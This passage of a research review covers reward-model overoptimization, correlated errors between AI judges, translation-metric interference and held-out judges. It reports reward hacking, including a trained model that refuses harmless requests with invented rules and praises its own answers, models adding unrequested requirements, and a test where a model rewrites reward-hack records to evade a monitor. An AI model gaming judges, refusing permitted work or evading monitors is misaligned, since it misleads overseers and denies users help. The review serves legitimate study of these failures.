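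Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted the gold score up to 60,000. That is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. They are less sure of the reinforcement-learning formula near the start of optimization, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the smaller judges' own scores, which rise roughly in proportion to $d$.

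They attribute the falling part of the curve mainly to outputs unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers. Independent error, as in the $q + e$ model, would lower $\alpha$ but could not make the curve fall.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 outputs to choose from, the judge picked "a sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado and scored it much higher, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

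### Bigger judges, more data and KL penalties

Larger judges tolerated more optimization. Under best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the judge's size. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on size, but $\beta$ fell steadily as judges grew, so the peak was higher and came after more optimization.

More data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, regardless of their size. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same 2,000 four times made no difference.

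The size of the model being optimized had less effect. A language model with 6 billion weights started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance. The difference between the judge's score and the gold score was also almost the same.

To keep the system close to the original, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that is proportional to the KL divergence between the two. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like stopping training early, because it limited how far the system moved. At any given distance from the original, the gold score was no better than without the penalty, while the judge's score was higher and therefore more inflated. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

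Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail altogether if the judge's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose one output in a million scores 1,000 because of such an error and the rest average zero. A system that produces these outputs 1 percent of the time raises its average score by about 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, even if its other outputs don't improve. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same rise would require at least 50 nats. The scores they measured did not allow such a large gain at so small a divergence. If 1 percent of outputs had been the best string they found, the average would have risen by about 0.02, with a divergence of 13 nats.

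KL distance is also a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement. When they plotted the gold score against the judge's score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be much too strict or too loose for another.

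### Does every curve have one peak?

The same rise and fall appears when there is no separate judge. In direct preference optimization, developers train the language model straight from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the model itself acts as an implicit judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise posts, using three methods of this kind. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold score, quality again rose and then fell as KL grew. Models allowed to move far often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in $d$, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact equation.

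Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that as $n$ grows under best-of-n, true quality either rises steadily, falls steadily, or changes direction exactly once. If so, a developer who saw human ratings rise and then start to fall would know that generating more outputs could only make things worse.

They state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too strong. It holds if average quality turns at most once as the judge's score increases. But suppose quality is high for outputs the judge scores fairly well, low for those in roughly its top 1 percent, and high again at the very top. If quality is $u - u^{100} + u^{10000}$ at position $u$ in the judge's ranking, then best-of-n gives

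$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+100} + \frac{n}{n+10000}.$$

This is 0.82 at $n = 10$, 0.18 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 0.51 at $n = 10{,}000$, so it changes direction twice. Such a judge may be unusual, and the averaged curves that Gao and colleagues measured have a single peak. Still, a developer has to measure the curve for their own judge.

### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues left open how much further one can optimize with more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If people or a gold judge have made $M$ comparisons and the system may move by at most $K$ nats, then the largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

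$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues start with choosing the best of $N$ outputs whose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected quality of the best output is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ outputs, and only a share $p$ of them are relevant to a given prompt. A judge trained only on this data can do no better than pick the best of the relevant outputs, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Separately, a system that moves by at most $K$ nats can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The smaller limit applies, and they construct a method that comes within a constant factor of it.

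This suggests letting the KL budget $K$ grow in step with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, while a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, KL is about $\log n - 1$, so $n$ could grow roughly in proportion to $M$. That may be too fast, since the proven achievable gain depends on $\sqrt{M}$ rather than $M$.

To test the law, they used a gold judge with 70 billion weights and trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and, for each judge, found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 outputs. For the smallest judge, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3 percent, and $M$ explained 57.1 percent. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent,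 and for the smallest judge the test could not distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$. With the larger judges and noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better.

Either way, large increases in data bring small gains. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest judge training set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

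The revision supports the first part of Gao and colleagues' curve, because both give a gain that initially grows with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. It also adds a data rule that Gao and colleagues lacked. It doesn't replace their account of the decline, because the ideal judge in Aouad and colleagues' theory makes the best possible use of the comparisons, and quality under such a judge levels off without falling. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted outputs from an existing language model without training any model against their judges, so the law still needs testing under full reinforcement learning.

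### When the gold judge is a model too

Most of these curves are limited because the gold judge is also a learned judge. They show when a small model stops agreeing with a larger one, but people might disagree with both. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out the mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. The gold judge also has to score optimized outputs that may be unlike anything in its training data. If it shares the smaller judge's errors, it will miss some of the decline. In the riddle about holes, the gold judge scored an answer about a pothole 0.55, higher than the sponge.

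Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges of creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold judge was a language model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and it was right 79 percent of the time. They used its labels to train smaller judges. Some reasoned in writing before choosing a story, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories. But when they trained story-writing models on the smaller judges' choices, the verdict-only judges led to higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons.

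In one run with a reasoning judge, the gold Elo rating (calculated from wins and losses, as in chess) rose to 803 and then fell to 501. But the gold judge was also verdict-only and may simply have shared the preferences of the judges that won. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, larger model to compare the best stories from each side, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one setting, 94 percent of the verdict-only side's highest-rated outputs began with the same line. A reader who saw several of them would surely mind the repetition, but the gold judge compared stories two at a time.

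The choice of gold judge can determine whether a reversal appears. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, researchers trained language models on preferences from three sources and evaluated each model with the same source. Quality rose and then fell with human preferences and with a varied, deliberately noisy set of simulated raters. It didn't fall with a single GPT-4 prompt, although GPT-4 agreed with the majority of people slightly more often than the simulated raters did. A developer relying on GPT-4 would have kept optimizing for too long. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels produce worse judges, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues found reversals with perfectly consistent labels.

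Studies without a gold model confirm the reversal. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained summarisers against a reward model to different degrees and had people compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured true quality by accuracy on questions with checkable answers. They had an open reward model choose among a small language model's answers. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 answers to choose from. On a set of harder and more varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. By the usual formula, 512 answers correspond to only 5.2 nats. With the same judge and language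 model, this amount of optimization lowered accuracy from its peak by about a tenth on the mathematics problems and nine tenths on the harder tasks.

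## Does a related judge still give a fair reading?

A developer who distrusts the training judge can score the same outputs with a second judge. But if the two judges are related, the second may repeat some of the errors that led the first to score those outputs highly.

### How much of the inflation carries over

The previous section's model, in which the training judge's score is $s_1 = q + e_1$, can include a second judge with the score $s_2 = q + e_2$. Its errors are also standard normal and independent of quality, but they correlate with the training judge's errors at $r$. When the training judge overrates an output by some amount, the second judge overrates it on average by $r$ times that amount. Half of a selected output's score is quality and half is error, so

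$$\mathbb{E}[s_2 \mid s_1] = \frac{s_1}{2} + r\,\frac{s_1}{2} = \frac{s_1}{2}(1+r).$$

The output that the first judge scores highest out of 100 has an average score of 3.55 and an average quality of 1.77, so the second judge's score for it averages $1.77(1+r)$. With $r = 0$, this equals the true quality. With $r = 0.5$, it is 2.66, and half of the inflation remains. With $r = 1$, it is as inflated as the first judge's score, so the second judge adds no information.

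Even a weakly related judge can rank systems wrongly. The rival system in the earlier example had a real gain of 2.0, more than the selected system's 1.77. The second judge ranks the rival first only if $r$ is below about 0.13.

The share of the inflation that carries over to the second judge also depends on the size of that judge's errors. If its errors have standard deviation $\sigma_2$ and the training judge's have $\sigma_1$, the share is $r\sigma_2/\sigma_1$. For example, if the second judge's errors are twice as large as the training judge's and $r = 0.5$, all of the inflation carries over.

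The model assumes $r$ is the same for all outputs, which is optimistic. Suppose both judges give a score of 8 to the one-in-1,000 trick outputs whose quality is −3, and their errors on everything else are independent. Their overall error correlation is then only about 0.11. Yet when the system generates 1,000 outputs, a trick output usually gets the top score, and the second judge overrates it just as much as the first.

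### Where shared errors come from

Judges can share a bias because they were trained and tested on the same ratings. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects professional ratings of translations every year, and developers train and test many translation metrics on them. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, found that popular metrics generally track adequacy (whether a translation keeps the meaning) more closely than fluency. They also found that WMT's tests of metrics favour those that track adequacy, partly because the translation systems in these tests differ more in adequacy than in fluency. Developers who use those tests to choose metrics will therefore tend to choose ones that favour adequacy too.

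Judges can also inherit errors from the pretrained network they start from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of open language models. One developer had trained a pair of these models, one from each family, on the same preference data. When the two scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest and the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The same difference appeared in the language models before any preference training, and it persisted when the team trained its own reward models on identical data.

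Judges that share a network don't necessarily make the same errors, though. HPS, PickScore and Aesthetic Score all use CLIP to judge generated images. When Hong and colleagues trained an image generator on HPS, Aesthetic Score also rose, but PickScore didn't rise consistently. PickScore might have seemed more likely to rise, because it and HPS are both versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, while Aesthetic Score only adds a small network on top of CLIP's features.

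A third source is a common teacher. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge overrates a student model's answers when the judge is related to the language model that wrote the student's training data. This can happen even when nobody optimizes against the judge. Judges trained on labels from a single model may likewise all learn that model's mistakes. The next section describes an experiment on this with distilled judges.

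Outsiders often can't tell which judges are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated a connection. Across all pairs on that leaderboard, models gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

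### Measuring relatedness

The obvious check is to correlate two judges' scores, but two good judges will agree simply because both track quality. In the model, with quality variance $\sigma_q^2$ and error variance $\sigma_e^2$ for both judges,

$$\mathrm{corr}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + r\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

The scores of COMET and BLEURT, two learned translation metrics, correlate at 0.75 on one test set. If error varies as much as quality, this implies a correlation of $r = 0.5$ between the two metrics' errors. If error has a third of quality's variance, it implies $r = 0$. So we can't tell from the correlation between scores alone whether a related judge would repeat half of the optimized judge's inflation or none of it.

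The way to find $r$ is to put both judges on the scale of the human ratings $h$, subtract the rating from each score, and correlate what is left:

$$\hat{r} = \mathrm{corr}(s_1 - h,\; s_2 - h).$$

The ratings have to be reliable, because a rater's mistake changes the difference between each judge's score and the rating, which makes the judges look related. If each output has one rating, and its noise is as large as a judge's error, these differences will have a correlation of 0.5 even when the two judges' errors are independent. Averaging ten ratings per output reduces this to 0.09.

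Kim and colleagues used this method on 20 language models that rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Noise in the researchers' hand labels may account for part of this correlation.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, correlated the mistakes of ten judges that only pick the better of two answers. The judges were made from five small open models, each with two prompts, and the average correlation was 0.21. When the researchers reversed up to 10 percent of the reference labels, the average rose only to 0.23, so label noise probably explains little of the correlation. Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time on a shared set of 400 pairs, but their mistakes correlated at 0.56 even though they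 came from different companies.

The correlation between the mistakes of a strong judge and those of a small open one was only 0.07. This is partly because judges with error rates of 11 and 34 percent can't reach a correlation above about 0.49, but 0.07 is still far below that limit. Whether two judges were built on the same model was a poor guide to how correlated their mistakes were. Compared with judges built on different models, those sharing a model had slightly less correlated mistakes on one dataset and more correlated mistakes on another.

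*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between general language models and specialised "decision models" with a different underlying network. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The paper lists several possible reasons, including shared training data and overly literal reading of the grading rules. The human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions, which the judges would all have missed only because no one had told them.

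All these correlations come from ordinary outputs. As the trick outputs show, a developer also needs human ratings of an optimized system's outputs to find out whether a second judge can check that system.

### Choosing translations with one metric and scoring them with nine

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when developers use the same metric, or related ones, to both tune and evaluate a translation system. They call this metric interference, or MINT.

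They had a translation model, Tower-v2, write 20 candidate translations of each sentence and then chose among them by minimum Bayes risk decoding. This method treats the candidates as stand-ins for human reference translations. It scores each candidate $h$ against every candidate $h'$ with a metric $u$ and keeps the one with the highest average:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h'} u(h, h').$$

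The table gives the results for English-to-Chinese translation. The model produces the default output by always choosing the most likely next token. The first five metrics are learned. BLEU and chrF are formulas that count the words or characters a translation shares with a human reference.

| Scoring metric | Default output | Chosen by COMET | Chosen by BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
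| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

The last two of the nine metrics, no-reference versions of xCOMET and MetricX, also improved. A developer who chose translations with COMET would report an improvement if they checked them with xCOMET, MetricX or CometKiwi, but a clear decline if they checked with chrF or BLEU. COMET scores fell slightly when translations were chosen with BLEURT, and BLEURT scores fell slightly when they were chosen with COMET, but both rose for the other three language pairs tested.

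The averages do not show what happened to individual sentences. As a baseline, Pombal and colleagues compared the default outputs of a large and a small Tower model, which were produced without using a metric to choose between translations. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70 percent of sentences. When they compared translations chosen using COMET with the default output, the two metrics still agreed for about 63 percent. For roughly a third of sentences, COMET rose but chrF did not, and these sentences caused the disagreement in the averages. Where chrF was unchanged, COMET was typically almost two points higher.

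Choosing by BLEURT distorted COMET scores in the same way, though less. COMET's average barely changed, but chrF had dropped so far that COMET would have dropped much further if the two metrics had kept their usual relation.

Pombal and colleagues then replaced chrF with human scores from WMT's 2024 contest. They compared GPT-4 and a Tower system with four other systems. Of the six, only the Tower system had used COMET to choose its translations. For the same advantage over the four in human scores, the Tower system got a larger advantage in COMET than GPT-4 did. It ranked first for every language pair in the contest by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings.

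Filtering training data had a milder effect. Pombal and colleagues trained a small language model on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million, chosen at random or by one of three metrics. Each metric usually gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics also gave better scores to filtered data than to random selection. Filtering by CometKiwi improved scores on all nine metrics in all four language pairs. For English to Chinese, BLEU rose from 21.7 to 26.2. A metric has less control over the result when it filters training data than when it picks each final translation.

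A milder effect can still be harmful. For English to German, filtering by the no-reference version of xCOMET lowered COMET from 69.3 to 65.5, CometKiwi from 65.8 to 59.2 and chrF from 50.8 to 39.6, but the version of xCOMET that uses a reference rose from 62.3 to 64.9. No one rated these translations, but a check using only the metric most closely related to the filter would have missed what looks like serious damage.

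### When people agree with the metric

A fall in BLEU or chrF is weak evidence of harm, because a good translation may use different words from the reference. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, used BLEURT to choose among 1,000 candidate translations from English to German. BLEU fell from 34.3 to 25.4, but professional translators found fewer errors. The translators' error score, which counts 1 for most minor errors and 5 for a major one, fell from 2.03 to 1.66. The drop in chrF that Pombal and colleagues observed could therefore accompany a real improvement.

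Freitag and colleagues also tried choosing translations with COMET-QE, which scores each candidate without a reference, and this time the drop in BLEU reflected a real loss of quality. The table includes an earlier version of COMET-QE as a related judge. The last column shows translators' ratings of a sample on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Translations | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | Translators' rating |
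|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34.3 | 71.6 | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 4.67 |
| Chosen by COMET-QE 2021 | 15.2 | 63.1 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |

The 2020 version gave nearly the same score to the translations people liked most and least. BLEURT, which is from a different family, scored the least-liked translations lower. BLEU fell in both cases, so the direction of the change alone could not show which selection had worked.

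The two methods also treat unusual candidates differently, which may explain the outcome. Minimum Bayes risk decoding penalises a candidate that is unlike the rest. COMET-QE alone did not, and it sometimes chose translations unrelated to the source sentence. But BLEURT's success depended on good candidates. With a smaller translation model, choosing by BLEURT raised the BLEURT score slightly but lowered the translators' rating from 4.31 to 3.55.

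Later human ratings are mixed. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that learned metrics overrate translations chosen by a related metric, and that choosing with a single metric did not generally beat the default output. But *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports a blind check of 200 pairs of translations that metrics had ranked, in which raters agreed with the ranking in 112 cases, disagreed in 66 and saw a tie in 22. *Mending the Holes* (2026) trained a translation model by reinforcement learning with a reward designed to resist hacking. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, raters preferred the trained model's output in 42 percent of cases and the original model's in 24 percent. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51 and 10 percent.

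Metrics can also rank systems differently because they measure different things. Shayegh and colleagues found that 26 to 33 percent of system pairs in recent WMT data rank one way by adequacy and the other way by fluency. For those pairs, a metric that tracks adequacy and one that tracks fluency will give opposite rankings, even if both are accurate.

### Correcting a distorted score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MINTADJUST, that needs no human ratings. They train a regression model on translations chosen without COMET to predict each one's COMET score from its chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. They then apply the model to every system being compared and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one. If translations chosen using COMET have higher COMET scores than the model predicts from the other metrics, the adjusted score leaves out the excess.

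The test compared the Tower system with each of its rivals on 11 language pairs from the 2024 contest. The measure is soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 if the metric's scores and the human ratings give the same statistical confidence that one system is better than the other, and 0 if they favour opposite systems with complete confidence.

| Score used | All rivals | Strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
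| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Although COMET had chosen the translations, replacing it with another learned metric did not make the ranking more accurate. This counts against the common practice of tuning with one metric and evaluating with another. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) follows a more careful version of this practice, using one metric for selection, five others for scoring, including xCOMET and MetricX, and a human evaluation for one language pair.

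The correction's gain over plain COMET is tiny. Pombal and colleagues count MINTADJUST as the best method on five of the 11 language pairs, but it did worse than COMET on some, scoring 0.72 against COMET's 0.81 for English to Ukrainian. The crude chrF was worst on average but most accurate on four pairs. For English to Japanese it reached 0.77, while the four learned metrics scored between 0.55 and 0.57. This would be expected if the learned metrics share an error that chrF does not.

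MINTADJUST assumes that someone knows which metric interfered and has translations that this metric didn't influence. It also assumes that the other metrics are less distorted. With only one other metric, the correction would do little more than rescale that metric's scores, and any shared error would remain. Using several metrics helps only if their errors partly cancel. If COMET's scores had reflected a real improvement that the other metrics' scores did not, the correction would remove the credit for that improvement too.

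The choice of metrics made more difference than the correction. Accuracy rose to 0.866 when Pombal and colleagues used only metrics that compare a translation with a human reference and trained the correction on all the other systems' translations. They found this combination by trying 18 combinations on the same test set, so the result still needs to be confirmed on new data.

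## When does keeping a judge out of training work?

Correcting the score of a compromised metric is difficult, so many developers keep one judge out of training and use it only for evaluation. This worked for the speech network trained on PESQ, whose failure showed up in its POLQA score. The results are less reassuring with language-model judges.

### A held-out judge that rewarded refusals

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same design as Gao and colleagues, with a gold judge standing in for human raters. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored answers to users' instructions from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, on about 164,000 of these scores.

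Some of the smaller judges learned to give a score directly. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then training with a reward for matching its scores. The team then used each judge's scores to train three language models of 4 to 8 billion weights by reinforcement learning. The gold judge was not used in this training, and it graded the trained models on 1,000 new instructions.

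Most of the models trained on direct judges eventually received the top score of 9 from their training judge, but their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and led to higher peaks. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall at any of the four strengths tried. The held-out judge was useful in these runs because its scores showed a decline that the training judge's scores did not.

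With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion weights, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with one of these judges, they found the same deception throughout. The model refused harmless requests, justified the refusal with an invented rule, and added claims that its own answer was good. The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about answers written to win a high score. The team reworded the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still gave such answers high scores. No panel of raters assessed the outputs, but refusing to write a harmless essay is clearly a bad answer.

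The gold judge probably failed because the training judges had learned to reason as it did. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the gold judge's scores without its written reasoning, the gold scores of models trained against them reversed, as they had with direct judges. The training judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning seem to have picked up its weaknesses too, so a model that learned to exploit them could also exploit the gold judge. The training judges that worked most like the gold judge did best by its scores, as in the creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, but this is only weak evidence that they were better judges.

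The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The model trained from Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.6 percent on the benchmark's 250 creative-writing prompts, ahead of much stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Another model, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent on the same prompts and 86.2 percent on the benchmark's 500 harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics. Its outputs added requirements the user had never made, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as genuine.

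The success did not carry over evenly. The first model scored only 39.1 percent on the harder prompts, though that is still far above the 8.2 percent scored by a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. The models that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower on the benchmark.

OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share training data. A simpler explanation, which would apply even to unrelated models, is that a language-model judge reads its grading instructions and the answer as one text, so anything written in the answer can influence the grade. A held-out judge can therefore fail because the training judge learned from it, or because both have a weakness common to language-model judges.

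### Why accuracy is a poor guide

The table can help show whether choosing the most accurate judge for training would avoid these failures. It compares each small judge's accuracy with what happened to the gold score in training. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score in training |
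|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Reversed |
| 14B, direct, with grading criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Reversed |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Reversed |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Two judges with agreement of about 86 led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement led to a reversal. *R-Align* (2026) reports a similar split between two reasoning judges with comparable accuracy on three standard benchmarks. The researchers used each judge to train the same language model, and the reward rose steadily in both cases. With one judge, the model kept improving on tests of science, coding and following instructions, but with the other its average score collapsed.

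A judge's benchmark score can be a poor guide to training results, partly because the benchmark's prompts may differ from the training prompts. In the experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a judge's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 predicted training results much less well than its accuracy on prompts from the training set. The benchmark's own paper, *RewardBench 2* (2025), finds that benchmark scores strongly predict how well a judge does in best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, results also depend on whether the judge and the model in training descend from the same base model. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further than best-of-n can, so it is more likely to reach outputs that a fixed test doesn't cover.

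A judge can also be accurate but give scores that are too coarse to train on. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against that question's list of criteria, either marking each one true or false or rating it from 0 to 10, and the reward was a weighted average of these scores. Ratings produced better models than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B, the larger of the two training judges, ratings did better in seven of eight, even though they agreed less often than the verdicts did with labels from three stronger models.

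The explanation lies in the training method, GRPO, which Liu and colleagues also used. It generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces each answer according to its advantage, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose six of eight answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. Then 15 of the 28 pairs are ties, and training treats the six top answers alike even if some are better. If all eight tie, the prompt contributes nothing to training. Ratings reduced the share of ties in all eight settings that Zhang and colleagues measured.

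But the gains were small. In one typical comparison, the score rose from 0.261 to 0.269, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.004. Accuracy and usefulness also went together in the study's other comparisons. Judges that gave their verdict before explaining it were usually more accurate and led to better models, while grading all the criteria in one call mostly reduced accuracy and led to worse models. So accuracy is worth having, but measuring it can't replace testing the judge in training.

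The final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, had no part in training, but it is a larger sibling of GPT-OSS-20B, and shared preferences may account for some of the lead that ratings had when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. Being related to the grader did not always give a judge an advantage, though. When judges gave feedback on finished answers, an unrelated Qwen3 judge improved them more than GPT-OSS-20B did in every matched comparison, according to the same grader.

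Accuracy figures also omit how often the model in training produces the outputs that a judge overrates. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) studies this for judges that accept or reject answers. If a judge accepts a type of bad answer with probability $p$, and accepts a share $q$ of all the answers in the group, the expected advantage of the bad answer is proportional to

$$\frac{p-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

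For a loophole that succeeds 90 percent of the time, this value is 0.8 if the judge accepts half of all answers but only 0.25 if it accepts 80 percent. Training can reward a loophole only if the model sometimes tries it. In four runs with predictions fixed in advance, the judge's error rate alone identified none of the loopholes that won. A score that also accounted for how often the model tried each loophole identified three.

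### How a held-out judge becomes a target

Developers can optimize against a held-out judge without training on it. Suppose a team saves 20 equally good checkpoints, or copies of a model at different stages of training. Their held-out scores still differ, with a standard deviation of one point, because of the judge's errors and the choice of test prompts. If the team releases the checkpoint with the best score, that score will be 1.9 points too high on average. With 100 checkpoints, it will be 2.5 points too high. Publishing scores can lead a whole field to optimize against a judge in the same way, as happened with FID.

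Small test sets make overfitting worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that never trained its judge on human labels but adjusted the judge's instructions until it agreed with the labels on 80 percent of a 15-item subset. On the full set of 54 items, agreement was 51.9 percent with the same instructions.

A held-out judge is easier to evade when someone can see its responses and try again. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test of the monitor that looks for reward hacking during training. The company had the model rewrite records of reward hacks to make them harder to detect. With one attempt, none of the hacks fell below the level at which Anthropic would treat them as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 percent did. Anthropic considers this test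 unrealistically hard because it does not train against the monitor, but the test is still a good measure of how much protection a held-out judge can lose to repeated feedback.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how quickly ordinary checks can make a held-out dataset unreliable. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, selected the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and predicted labels by a vote among them. The vote was right more than 63 percent of the time on the held-out data, although no method's true accuracy could exceed 50 percent. Each selected attribute beat chance on the held-out set by well under a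 percentage point, but the vote combined 500 of these small accidental advantages.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls access to the held-out set. A developer asks for the average of some quantity, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm compares the averages on the training and held-out sets. If the difference is below a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training average, so the developer learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average plus noise and subtracts one from a budget $B$. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

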